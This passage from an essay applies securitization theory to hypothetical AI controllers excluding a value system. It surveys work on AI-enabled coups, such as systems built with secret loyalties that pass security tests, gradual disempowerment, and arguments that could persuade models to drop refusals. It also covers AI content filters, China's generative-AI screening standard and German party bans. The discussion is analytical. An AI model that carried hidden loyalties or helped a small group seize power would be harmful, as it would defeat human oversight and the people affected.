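The INSS article, by Ori Wertman and Kaunert himself, objects more broadly that once scholars allow for several audiences, the list has no natural end, and that none of these models explains why one group's agreement is essential while another's is not. It argues that some audiences matter because the law gives them a say, and others because the people involved perceive their support as necessary, regardless of the law. *‘Securitization’ revisited* recommends looking for the "enabling audience", the one that ultimately empowers somebody to act.

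The idea of an enabling audience suggests asking whose refusal would stop the AI controllers. A technician who can shut down a data centre is part of that audience even if nobody has addressed a speech to her, while millions of convinced citizens who could not have stopped anything are closer to spectators. The controllers may also misjudge whom they need, and so try to persuade people who can't stop them or overlook people who can.

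Audiences can do more than accept or refuse a claim. INSS cites Adam Côté's argument (2016) that they help shape both the threat and the response. For example, a company's staff might agree that some group is dangerous but insist on monitoring it instead of excluding it. Controllers who needed nobody's agreement would lose this source of correction too.

### Rulers who don't need votes

Stritzel asks what happens to the theory if the securitizing actor is a dictator. Acceptance suggests a voluntary choice, but people in a dictatorship may keep quiet out of fear. Vuori reports a common view that the theory works only in democracies, because a ruler who faces no democratic process has no need to get around one.

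Vuori (2008), in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation*, set out to apply the theory to non-democratic systems, and his 2011 book develops the argument through four Chinese cases. Vuori argues that dictators also make security claims because "even tyrants need people to do their bidding", and nobody can rule by coercion alone in the long term. When Mahathir Mohamad's government in Malaysia detained university staff under the Internal Security Act in 1987, it needed to justify this publicly, because using emergency powers without explanation might have looked like abuse. In 1989 China's leaders declared martial law in parts of Beijing, although the party could already override the law. Vuori asks whether they were seeking legitimacy for breaking the moral rules that people expected a leadership to follow. All societies have some such rules, so even a dictator can want an excuse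 for breaking them.

Vuori identifies five purposes a security claim can serve. In each case, the speaker first claims that something is a threat and then warns what will happen if nobody deals with it. The third step depends on the purpose, as does what the speaker needs from the audience.

| Purpose | Third step | Audience | What the speaker needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting an issue on the agenda | Urging | People with the power to decide | Agreement to take up the issue |
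| Legitimating future acts | Requesting | Those who judge legitimacy, such as voters, journalists or rival factions | Acceptance, which they can refuse |
| Deterrence | Declaring | The alleged threat itself | Fear of what the speaker might do |
| Control | Requiring | People under the speaker's authority | Obedience |
| Legitimating past acts | Explaining | Those who judge legitimacy | Acceptance of the reasons given |

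Vuori takes examples of four of these purposes from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and their aftermath. George W. Bush's speech the next day asked the country and Congress to accept emergency measures. The UN Security Council declared international terrorism one of the most serious threats to peace, which Vuori reads partly as a signal to anyone planning further attacks. NATO invoked its mutual defence clause, after which American requests for eight specific measures had the force of requirements. In March 2004, Blair was still explaining why the danger had been urgent enough to justify invading Iraq a year earlier. Vuori's example of the remaining purpose is the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, whose members could not impose international control of atomic energy themselves and so urged the American public to support it.

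Suppose a company controlled the most capable AI and wanted to deny successionists any share of the future. If it asked a legislature for permission, the legislature could say no. If it ordered its employees to cut off successionists' access to computing power, it would need them to obey. But if it told successionists that it would treat any attempt to acquire computing power as an attack, nobody would have to approve. Successionists would only have to believe that the company was able and willing to act. AI could make deterrence more credible, make obedient employees less necessary, and weaken the company's reasons to seek acceptance at all.

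This also makes silence hard to interpret. Vuori notes that a controlled silence can be a sign of successful securitization, because a ruler may only want people not to protest. But he also counts deliberate non-participation as resistance, and says it is frequent in China. The difference matters to a ruler who needs people's work, but a ruler who doesn't need it can ignore the difference as long as people stay quiet.

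### If machines replace the people who could refuse

Past campaigns against a value system or way of life have employed many people, such as the large numbers of police and officials in Xinjiang. Some people in such a campaign may refuse orders, stall or leak documents, and a ruler who expects this has a reason to keep them convinced that the threat is real.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation in a coup, even in established democracies. Today, coup plotters have to win over enough of the armed forces, or at least persuade them to stay out of it, and anyone they approach might report the plot. The paper describes three ways around this problem. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. People who run an AI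 project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is better than everyone else at strategy, weapons development and cyberattacks, and use it to accumulate power until nobody could resist.

To prevent this, Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the most capable systems among several parties. Many of these proposals would create or preserve an audience, because they would let more people notice a plot and refuse to go along with it.

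One objection is that the argument requires AI to do nearly all the work of an army and a civil service. Software may replace an intelligence analyst long before any machine can guard a building or repair a transformer. As long as some human work remains essential, the people who do it could have more leverage, since there would be fewer of them and each would be harder to replace, although having fewer of them would also make them easier to bribe or watch.

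Another objection is that replacing people takes time, and those who still have power would see it happening. Army officers would presumably notice that they were handing over their weapons to machines that answered to one person. But each step could have an innocent reason, such as saving money or lives, and a securitizing move could supply a more urgent one. If a rival power is automating its army, and defeat would mean the end of everything we value, then keeping humans in the chain of command can look like a fatal delay. Officers who accepted this claim would be agreeing to measures that removed them from the audience whose acceptance is needed.

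Would-be dictators would also have to trust AI systems that they couldn't fully check, and that might be unreliable or secretly loyal to someone else. That gives them reason to hesitate, though plotters have often gone ahead with unreliable human allies. And if several states and companies had AI of similar strength, no single group could ignore the others. These objections don't remove the danger, but they suggest that it depends on one group having much stronger AI than everyone else, and on that AI being considerably more capable and dependable than the people who usually take part in coups.

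In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors describe a slower route to a similar result, which requires neither a plot nor an AI that turns against its makers. Governments and markets have served people's interests partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions lose a reason to care about what people want, and those that keep relying on slower, more expensive humans fall behind their competitors. These changes can reinforce one another. For instance, companies that profit from AI can lobby for rules that suit them, and a state that taxes those companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

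In this scenario, a value system could lose its share of the future without anybody calling it a threat. Its holders might still vote and speak freely, but with little effect. Other people could disapprove of this and be just as powerless to change it.

How worrying this is depends on how much people's influence rests on their usefulness. States with large oil revenues are a rough comparison, since they depend less on taxing their citizens. Several are autocracies, but Norway has remained a democracy, so laws and habits evidently matter too. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs Norwegians to run the country, so it is only a partial test of the argument.

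People might also keep their influence by owning AI systems, or shares in the companies that own them, but ownership is already unequal, and property is only worth something if the state keeps enforcing it. A more promising option seems to be that AI could advise people honestly about their own interests and help them organise before they lost much power. That would reduce ignorance and perhaps make coordination easier, but it would help less if people could already see where a race was leading and still couldn't leave it without falling behind.

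### Who could still refuse

AI controllers today still depend on many people. The closest to them are their employees, who could withhold their skills, stop keeping secrets, or refuse particular instructions. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,100 signatories when it appeared in July 2026, so staff can evidently organise in large numbers. But signing a letter is much easier than walking out, and we can't infer from it what the signatories would do if their employer proposed to exclude a value system that they found frightening. People who worry about how AI is developing could be especially receptive to some claims that a value system is a threat. Employees' leverage will also shrink as AI does more of the research that companies now need them for.

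If one company barred successionists from its models but a rival refused to do the same, the ban would achieve little. Competition would no longer protect successionists if one developer got far ahead, or if the rivals shared the same fear and agreed to act together.

Chip makers could withhold new hardware, and power companies could withhold electricity. A data centre without power stops almost immediately unless it has its own supply, whereas chips that are already installed can keep running for years after an embargo begins. Either kind of supplier would lose a very large customer, and a government that sided with the controllers could order it to keep supplying them.

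Courts could refuse to accept a security claim as a legal justification, as they sometimes do when reviewing government decisions. But officials have to enforce court rulings. If AI systems did the enforcing and took orders only from the controllers, a ruling that an exclusion was unlawful could have no effect.

Other states have the most ways to resist, since they could block trade, deny access to materials, or threaten sabotage or war. They are also the hardest to replace with AI, because they don't work for the controllers. But a foreign government may care mainly about its own share of the future. If the controllers offered it a generous share, it might not object to the exclusion of a small and unpopular group elsewhere.

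The last possible audience is the AI itself. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The company argues, much as Davidson and his co-authors do, that power grabs have needed many people's help, and that if AI replaces those people, its refusal could serve as a similar check. Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, has ruled out using them for targeted or large-scale exclusion.

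Developers who train a model in this way give it a role much like an audience's, because it has to judge what is legitimate. Controllers could try a securitizing move on the model by claiming that the people they wanted to exclude were about to destroy everyone else, and they would also control most of the evidence it saw. Anthropic has anticipated part of this problem with a fixed prohibition on the most extreme seizures of power, which Claude is supposed to keep even when an argument against it seems compelling. Less extreme cases, which might well include a slow exclusion that followed legal procedures, depend on Claude's judgement.

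Relying too heavily on such refusals would be unwise. Training may not produce the behaviour a developer wants, and a developer that can train a model to refuse can usually train another to comply. Anthropic's constitution says that some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. Among ten thousand soldiers, some will probably refuse an order that others obey, but ten thousand copies of one model are likely to respond in much the same way. Their refusal could therefore stop an exclusion outright, but an argument that persuaded one copy to comply might persuade them all.

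### What is left without an audience

If none of these groups could stop the controllers any longer, then on one reading the theory would have nothing to add. Vuori says that securitizing something only makes sense when the speaker can't force others to accept it. He cites Jackson's finding that the theory is difficult or impossible to apply to Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, where leaders decide behind closed doors and govern in a constant state of emergency. The idea of exceptional measures would also be hard to apply, because if nobody can hold the controllers to any rule, it is hard to say what rule they are breaking. We could describe an exclusion more simply as coercion.

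The other reading is that controllers would keep making such claims because they had to persuade one another and themselves. Vuori's history supports the part about persuading one another, since powerful people in China evidently thought it worth persuading other powerful people. In his study of the Cultural Revolution, he analyses Lin Biao's speech to the Politburo on 18 May 1966 separately from the claims that the Chinese public heard. He also separates claims made inside the party from public ones in the later campaign against the spiritual movement Falungong.

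There is less evidence that rulers need to persuade themselves. Vuori suggests that official justifications sometimes serve as "autocommunication", in which rulers in effect address themselves, and that even a state unconstrained by law needs some legitimacy in the eyes of its own authorities. This is plausible, since most people dislike thinking of themselves as villains, but it is difficult to test. Wæver has stressed that analysing what politicians say can't reveal what they think, and a controller who needed nobody's help might leave few statements to analyse.

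Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, argues that a securitization can succeed without an audience's agreement. She counts it as successful if an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, that actor or somebody under its instructions then changes their behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by referring to that threat. The INSS article quotes an earlier article in which she calls the audience "a normative concept in analytical disguise", because she thinks it reflects Wæver's view of how politics should work rather than observation of how it does work. The INSS article disagrees and maintains that the audience's approval is essential.

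By Floyd's definition, a single AI controller could securitize a value system if he gave the threat as his reason for acting. If he excluded its holders without ever giving a reason, even her definition would not count this as securitization. Her definition lets researchers keep studying justifications after consent has stopped mattering. But it no longer distinguishes a controller who persuaded a suspicious parliament from one who issued a press release after the fact, and that difference could determine whether anyone was able to help the people facing exclusion.

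Which reading is better depends largely on how many controllers there are. If one person controls perfectly obedient machines, the first reading seems closer to the truth, and the remaining question is that person's character. If there are a dozen controllers who each have some independent power, the theory applies in the ordinary way to a very small audience. The second case seems more likely, at least initially, because companies and governments have boards, founders and ministers who don't fully trust one another. A small audience can be dangerously easy to convince, since its members may all expect a larger share if a rival value system gets nothing, and perhaps none of them holds the rival values. But one stubborn member can also block the decision, and the Eastern European regimes of 1989 fell partly because members of the elite stopped supporting them.

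The controllers' need for consent would also probably decline over years. During that time, they would be making claims to people who could still refuse, and they might ask those people for permission to depend on them less. Employees, officers or legislators who believed that a rival value system posed a mortal danger might agree to emergency powers or automated enforcement. By the time they concluded that they had been wrong about the danger, the controllers might no longer need their agreement.

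## How exclusion works through administrative routine

AI controllers may never need to ask permission to exclude a value system if refusing its holders is already part of somebody's job. A clerk can reject an application, and a filter can block an answer, without anyone claiming that survival is at stake. The Paris School has studied this kind of security since the 1990s, mostly in border control and policing. Its account fits the daily running of AI systems better than one centred on emergencies, but analysts who use it may be tempted to see security everywhere.

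### Professionals and unease

Bigo's "Security and Immigration" (2002) argues that people came to see migration as a security problem because many different actors exchanged fears until separate dangers looked like parts of one continuum, rather than because of rising crime or terrorism. The professionals who manage risk then use the authority they gained by pursuing terrorists, spies and counterfeiters to address new targets, such as migrants, activists who work across borders, and citizens with foreign parents. This can happen without bad faith. A unit that tracks terrorists has staff, software and a budget, and someone will eventually notice that the same tools could be used to track other people.

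*Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), an essay that Bigo co-wrote, describes these professionals as a "field", a term from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Police, soldiers, customs officers, intelligence services and private contractors compete within it over who has the expertise to say what is dangerous. The essay attributes the growing overlap between police and military work more to these bureaucratic struggles than to any dramatic change in crime. It also argues that a practice can serve a goal that nobody consciously chose, so looking for the person who planned an exclusion may be a mistake.

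Jef Huysmans makes a related argument in *What's in an act?* (2011), that practices and devices which look like "banal, little security nothings" have largely displaced speech acts. A new database field or a changed default setting might be an example. Huysmans also objects that the Copenhagen School's focus on decisive acts makes politics look like something only leaders do.

### From a category to a refusal

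Suppose a government wants to keep violent extremists out of the country, and an official writes the category "affiliated with an extremist movement" for its visa system. The wording matters a great deal because everyone who later uses the category will take it as given. In *The Banalisation of ‘Suspicion’*, Bigo contrasts traditional liberal security, which rests on evidence about an individual and on criminal law, with preventive security, which rests on "reasonable" suspicion and sorts data into specially created categories. Under preventive security, a person can match a category before doing anything wrong.

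Other staff then collect data, such as travel records, memberships and online posts, to identify people who fit the category. They tend to collect what is easy to record, so they may learn that someone subscribes to a radical magazine but usually not why that person reads it.

The data produce a score or a list. In an article in *Foucault Studies*, Bigo argues that suspicion of particular categories of people leads to "lists of persons of interest", and that the categories keep growing until they cover everyone. In *The state and surveillance fear and control*, Bigo and Delmas-Marty compare such prediction to Philip K. Dick's fictional "precrime" police, whose chief admits to detaining people who have broken no law. Dick's officers claim to know what each prisoner would have done, whereas a visa officer may have only a score and a threshold that somebody else chose.

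The officer then refuses the visa. From the officer's side, this is a correct application of the rules, and it takes a few minutes.

Finally, refusals can lead to more refusals. Imagine 10,000 applicants, of whom 10 are dangerous, and a screening system that flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 9 dangerous people and about 500 harmless ones. If the ministry refuses everyone flagged and counts each refusal as a success, it can report that it stopped more than 500 extremists, although fewer than 2 percent of them were dangerous. It could then cite that figure to request a larger database. The people it turned away can't prove the prediction wrong by visiting peacefully, and the refusal may count against them when they next apply. The data systems that police in Xinjiang have used show how far a state can take this process.

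The securitization of migration doesn't have to keep intensifying. Bello (2022), in *The spiralling of the securitisation*, describes it as a spiral rather than a linear process, with each global crisis having more worrying outcomes than the last. But Bello also finds that each crisis has brought many attempts to stop treating migration as a security challenge.

### Exception and routine

The two schools give different answers to four questions that matter to anyone facing exclusion.

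| Question | Copenhagen School | Paris School |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | A speaker with authority, usually a political leader | Officials, analysts, engineers and contractors |
| Must anyone be persuaded? | Yes, an audience has to accept the claim | Not about an emergency; staff only have to treat the task as normal work |
| Does anyone break rules? | Yes, or at least the claim makes it acceptable to do so | Usually not, since staff apply existing rules or make small changes to them |
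| Where can people contest the decision? | In public debate or parliament, often before the measures begin | In individual complaints, appeals and audits, usually afterwards |

The last difference is probably the most important in practice. Opponents of an emergency law know what they are opposing and when the vote is. People rejected by a screening system find out one at a time, often without being given a reason, and may not know that others have been rejected too. But routine exclusion produces documents and leaves the courts open, so a lawyer can challenge a written threshold. That may be impossible when a leader has suspended the courts. Routine exclusion is therefore not always harder to fight, but people have to find out about it first.

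Floyd accepts much of the Paris School's evidence but keeps the idea of a decisive moment. For liberal democracies, she counts a measure as exceptional if it needs a new law or emergency powers, or if it uses existing security agencies or emergency legislation for an issue they have not dealt with before. Anything that existing non-emergency law allows is ordinary. Ordinary measures can also complete a securitization, because her definition of success requires only a change of behaviour that the actor justifies by the threat, which need not be existential.

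The justification can be as modest as an order to "do Y in order to deal with (problem) Z". Researchers can therefore look for memos, which may survive even where nobody gave a speech. But her test could miss some of what interests Huysmans. If a category stays in the software for ten years after everyone has forgotten why it was there, people will still lose visas because of it without anyone giving a reason.

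Wæver asks how, if scholars recognise security by the language of threat and emergency, Huysmans can "see these new forms of security and know that they are security". Floyd answers that scholars should ask practitioners, and count as security policy whatever the practitioners regard as such. Other scholars, including Olaf Corry, prefer to treat much of this activity as risk management, with its own logic. Floyd rejects this approach because it again lets academics overrule the people they study.

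Exception and routine can also be stages of one process. Balzacq and colleagues call the study of practices "complementary" to the study of speech acts, and hold that what people say and what they do without words can produce the same effects. Their argument could be extended to a sequence in which a minister declares an emergency and creates an agency after an attack, the agency's staff apply its categories for years, and their statistics supply material for the next minister's speech. This seems to describe much counterterrorism well. But the order can vary, and the spread of old tools to new targets that Bigo described may need no new speech.

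### Filters that decide which views get served

Developers of AI systems make many small decisions of this kind. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a system. A behaviour specification describes how the system should respond, and can guide its training. A training-data filter removes material before the model is trained on it, and a classifier, often a smaller model, checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Developers need all of these for ordinary reasons, but they also determine whether a person with unusual values gets help.

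A hypothetical case shows how such tools could exclude successionists without anyone intending to, declaring successionism a threat, or breaking a rule. A developer writes a policy against "promoting harm to humanity" with people who want to build weapons in mind. An annotator, whose job is to label examples, marks a philosophical essay as a violation because it argues that it might be good if AI eventually replaced us, and the guidelines mention human extinction. A classifier trained on such labels starts blocking requests to edit similar essays, and the developer adds the blocked requests to the next round of training as further examples of violations.

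How easily the successionist could object depends on which tool excluded her view. She can read a published usage policy and criticise it. If a classifier blocks her request, she at least knows that something happened, though she may not learn why. If a filter removed most successionist writing from the training data, she would get a fluent answer from a model that represented her view poorly, and she would probably blame the model's lack of intelligence. A classifier is also more uniform than a visa office, where one clerk may bend a rule for an applicant who explains herself well.

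Governments can do something similar to a developer by excluding it from procurement, which leaves the company free to operate but unable to sell to them.

### China's screening standard

China provides the clearest documented case of routine ideological screening in AI. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It set out how companies should assess their services and required them to submit the results when filing those services with the authorities. The Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has been in force since 1 November 2025. It applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

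The national standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of other people, such as privacy. The remaining two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Companies have to check their data and models against these categories.

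| What the company checks | Requirement | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" | Main text |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | Reference appendix |
| Test questions for generated content | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Reference appendix |
| Sampled answers | At least 90 percent free of all 31 risks | Main text |
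| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95 percent refused | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | No more than 5 percent refused | Reference appendix |

The last column matters because the refusal rates are in an appendix labeled a reference method, which gives them a weaker status than the 90 percent rule. The 2024 document put the same rates in its main text.

Assessors test answers by drawing at least 1,000 questions from the bank of 2,000, and a model can pass with up to 100 bad answers per thousand. They test refusals by drawing at least 300 questions from each of two other banks, which contain at least 500 questions each. If they draw exactly 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and may refuse at most 15 of those it should answer.

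The rule against refusing too much means that a cautious company can't just train its model to stay silent about politics. The bank of questions that a model should answer covers China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the answers still have to avoid the 31 risks. The rule protects users from pointless refusals, but it also means that the screening affects what the model tells people as well as what it withholds.

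The minimum numbers suggest that the drafters cared most about the risks under socialist core values, followed by discrimination. The keyword library must have at least 200 entries for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for the other 14 risks. The bank of 2,000 questions must have at least 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others.

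The standard also fits Bigo's picture of a field of professionals quite well. The organisations that drafted it include companies subject to the screening, such as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, as well as several universities and a police research institute under the Ministry of Public Security. The companies also run much of the screening, and monthly and weekly updates let the results of one round shape the next. Companies may use the question bank to improve a model and must then test it again.

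Most of this screening applies to content, but some applies to users. Under the 2024 document, companies were to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in one day. The 2025 standard keeps the principle but lets each company choose the number and requires it to announce its rule to users. Companies must also accept complaints and set a time limit for handling them, but they write the complaint-handling rules themselves.

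It is less certain how strictly the authorities apply all this. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated both documents, doubts that the more stringent measures can be enforced while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing models quickly. The text is good evidence of what the authorities want companies to screen for, but weaker evidence of what a Chinese user will find blocked.

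### Telling a harm filter from an exclusion

Most filters on AI systems deal with concrete harms, such as fraud, malware or the sexual abuse of children, and someone who is refused help writing malware has not lost a share of the future. If every filter counts as securitization, the term loses its meaning, as Wæver feared "security" would.

This objection applies even to the Chinese standard. Its rules on trade secrets and privacy would be unremarkable in most countries, and the eight risks it lists under socialist core values include terrorism and ethnic hatred. CSET's note on the 2024 document likewise separates risks that are widely recognised internationally from those specific to China's censored internet. The core ideological items are few, and they include inciting people to "overthrow the socialist system" and harming the "national image".

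Floyd's practitioner test doesn't help much here, because it depends on what people call their work. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". CSET usually translates it as "safety", while the drafters' English title for the standard uses "security". Two companies could run identical filters, one called "safety" and the other "security", and a successionist would have no reason to care about the difference in name.

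A better test is whether the filter responds to what someone wants to do or to what they believe. If a successionist and a defender of human control both ask for help with a cyberattack and the system refuses both, it is filtering for harm. If both ask for help with a speech defending their views and only the defender of human control gets it, the system is disfavouring a value system. Outsiders could check this with matched requests. If a system refused 15 of 300 requests from one side and 30 of 300 equivalent requests from the other, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

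Another useful test is whether someone can describe the harm without mentioning the values. "This answer would help someone make a pathogen" passes, because it would be true whoever asked and whatever they believed. "This answer harms the national image" fails, because accurate criticism can do that too. The consequences for the person also matter. Closing the account of someone who also uses the system to run a business is more serious than refusing one dangerous request, and much more so if no comparable system is available.

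These tests won't settle every case. Some value systems recommend violence, so a fair filter on violence will block their holders' requests more often. A difference in overall refusal rates would therefore prove little unless the requests were comparable. Successionism raises a different difficulty because its central claim concerns the end of humanity. It seems reasonable to let people argue that replacement by AI could be good while refusing to help anyone bring it about by force, but an annotator with thirty seconds per example may not make that distinction reliably.

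A filter can also change from one kind into the other. A classifier built to catch terrorist propaganda might later cover "extremism", and then anything its operators find destabilising, much as the professionals Bigo describes moved from terrorists to activists. Each extension could look like routine maintenance. To notice the change, someone would have to keep the original definition and periodically compare it with what the classifier blocks.

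## How democracies ban parties whose values threaten the constitution

Several democracies have laws that specify who may accuse a political party of threatening the constitution, who decides whether the accusation is true, and what the party loses if it is. A filter or a risk score, by contrast, can exclude people without anyone having to prove that they are dangerous. Party bans are the best-known tool of militant democracy, a democracy's use of legal restrictions against groups that would use its freedoms to abolish it.

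### Loewenstein and the paradox

The term "militant democracy" comes from Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power. In 1937 he published two articles titled "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights" in the *American Political Science Review*. He saw fascism as a technique for gaining power more than a set of ideas. He compared democratic procedure to the Trojan horse, because fascists used free speech, free assembly and the right to stand for election to build a movement, and meant to abolish those rights once they governed.

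He proposed restricting fascists' rights before they could win. The second article surveyed laws that European democracies had already passed against party militias, political uniforms, incitement and subversive parties. He wanted every effort made to save democracy, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". In the vocabulary of securitization theory, democracy is the referent object, fascism is the existential threat, and the restrictions are exceptional measures.

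The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had taken the opposite view in 1932. He argued that a democracy that uses force to survive against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy, and that democrats should stay loyal to democratic principles even as their democracy collapses.

Events in Germany the following year partly supported both men. Hitler became chancellor legally, which is consistent with Loewenstein's argument. But before parliament voted on the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, the government had used an emergency decree to arrest the Communist deputies or drive them into hiding. The Act's 444 votes would have been enough even with all 81 Communists present, but the arrests showed everyone else that opposing the government could be dangerous. So a democracy's enemies may abolish it if it tolerates them, but whoever gains power may also misuse the means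 it has for excluding them.

### The German procedure

West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 made an exceptional measure, banning a political party, part of ordinary constitutional law. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) quotes Article 21, under which parties are unconstitutional if their aims or their supporters' behaviour show that they set out to impair or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the existence of the Federal Republic. Such a ban is an awkward case for the Copenhagen School because it is justified as a matter of survival but stays within the normal legal order.

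The free democratic basic order covers much less than the whole constitution, so a party may campaign to leave the European Union or to replace the federal system with a centralised one. The statute governing the domestic intelligence service lists the order's elements: free elections, a state bound by law, the right to form an opposition, a government that parliament can hold to account and replace, independent courts, no arbitrary rule, and the human rights in the Basic Law. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court reduced this list to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

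Only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat (the chamber representing the state governments) or the federal government can apply for a ban on a national party. The Constitutional Court then decides, and a ruling against the party needs a two-thirds majority (six of the eight judges in the responsible chamber). If the party loses, the court dissolves it and forbids substitute organisations. It can also confiscate the party's assets, and the party's members of parliament lose their seats.

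The domestic intelligence service may be watching a party long before anyone applies to ban it. It sorts organisations into stages by the strength of the evidence. The table uses the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, as its example.

| Stage | What the service needs | What it can do | When it applied to the AfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test case | First indications of anti-constitutional aims | Examine the party, but not yet with covert methods | 2019 |
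| Suspected case | Factual indications that are strong enough to justify observation | Use informants and surveillance, within limits of proportionality | From 2021; courts upheld it in 2022 and 2024 |
| Confirmed extremist | Indications that have hardened into certainty and shape the party as a whole | Use the same methods with a stronger justification | May 2025; a court suspended it in February 2026 |

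These labels have consequences even without a ban. VG Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), an order of Cologne's administrative court, mentions the loss of members and supporters, and possible consequences for people who hold firearms or work as civil servants. But the order also distinguishes observation from a ban. A party under observation can still stand for election, sit in parliament and receive state money. Only the Constitutional Court can declare it unconstitutional, and until then no official may act against the party's existence, however hostile it is to the constitution.

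### From hostile aims to real prospects

The first party to lose such a case was the Socialist Reich Party, a neo-Nazi party that had won 11 percent of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951. The Constitutional Court banned it in October 1952, less than a year after the government applied for the ban. The judges compared its programme, style and leading members with those of the Nazi Party and found them closely related.

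The case against the Communist Party took almost five years. By the time the court banned the party in August 1956, it had few voters left, having won 2.2 percent in the 1953 federal election. The court held that a party could be banned only if it both rejected the constitution's principles and had an "actively combative, aggressive attitude" towards the existing order. But a party could be unconstitutional even if nobody expected it to achieve its aims in the foreseeable future.

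Neither judgment would have done much to protect a small party with frightening ideas and no power. That changed with the National Democratic Party (NPD), an extreme-right party that went through two sets of proceedings. The first collapsed in 2003 because the intelligence services had informants in the party's leadership. Six votes were needed to continue, and three of the seven judges taking part thought the informants ruled out a fair trial. These judges worried that the state might be helping to shape the party it was trying to ban, and that some of the evidence might come from people on the state's payroll.

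The court ruled on the second application, from the Bundesrat, on 17 January 2017. It found that the NPD was working systematically to replace the constitutional order with a state built on an ethnically defined "national community", and that this aim violated human dignity. The court still refused to ban the party. It expressly abandoned its 1956 position and now required weighty, concrete indications that a party might succeed. The NPD had about 1 percent of the national vote, no seats in any state parliament, and no realistic prospect of gaining power by other means.

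This capability test has the advantage of leaving people free to hold repellent views as long as they have no means of imposing them. The judges did not require a high probability of success, so a government doesn't have to wait until an extremist party is about to take office. It may still have to wait until the party is dangerous, though, and a ban at that point would affect millions of voters.

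Parliament responded to the NPD judgment by creating a lesser sanction. Since 2017 the three bodies that can request a ban have also been able to ask the Constitutional Court to exclude a party from state funding for six years, after which they can ask for an extension. They must prove that the party's aims are hostile to the constitution, but not that it is capable of achieving them. In January 2024 the court imposed this sanction on the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat (The Homeland). The immediate effect was small because the party had already lost its direct subsidies through poor election results, but it also lost tax advantages.

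### Refah Partisi

Turkey's Refah Partisi (the Welfare Party), an Islamist party, came first in the 1995 general election with about 22 percent of the vote and then led a coalition government for a year. The country's Constitutional Court dissolved it in January 1998 for violating secularism and barred its leader, Necmettin Erbakan, from party politics for five years. In February 2003 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the ban.

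The court began from the principle that a party may campaign to change even the constitutional structure of the state if it uses legal and democratic means and the change itself is compatible with fundamental democratic principles. To decide whether a ban was necessary, the judges asked whether plausible evidence showed that the risk to democracy was sufficiently imminent, whether the leaders' and members' words and actions were attributable to the party as a whole, and whether those words and actions gave a clear picture of an undemocratic model of society that the party advocated.

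In Refah's case, the judges answered yes to each question. Erbakan had proposed that people should live under different legal systems according to their religion, other members had called for sharia, and some speeches left open whether the party might use force. The judges also cited an opinion poll from January 1997 that put Refah at 38 percent and suggested it might reach 67 percent about four years later. They held that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans.

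The case for Refah's intent was weaker than the case for its capability. When a smaller chamber of the court first upheld the ban in 2001, by four votes to three, the dissenting judges pointed out that nothing in the party's constitution or programme showed an undemocratic aim, and that many of the statements were isolated and several years old. Refah had spent a year in government without introducing a law to bring in sharia. Critics of the later judgment add that the judges treated sharia as one fixed set of rules, although Muslims interpret it in many ways and some of Refah's voters probably wanted little more than honest local government. An imminence test gives parties limited protection if a court can infer their aims from what their most alarming speakers say.

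### The AfD case

Unlike the NPD, which had hostile aims but no prospect of achieving them, the AfD plainly has prospects, having won 20.8 percent of the vote in the February 2025 federal election. The dispute is about whether its aims are hostile.

On 2 May 2025 the intelligence service announced that it had classified the AfD as a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation. It said its main reason was that the party defined the German people by ethnic descent, which devalued whole groups, such as German citizens with family roots in Muslim countries. The service later told the court that the AfD regarded Germans from immigrant families as an existential threat to the German people. Each side can be described as securitizing, because the service says the party's ideas endanger the constitutional order, and the party, according to the service, presents fellow citizens as a danger to the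 nation.

The AfD sued three days later. On 26 February 2026 the Cologne court ordered the service to stop using the classification until the court rules on the main case. The judges looked at the evidence more closely than is usual in urgent proceedings, because nobody could undo covert surveillance if the party later won.

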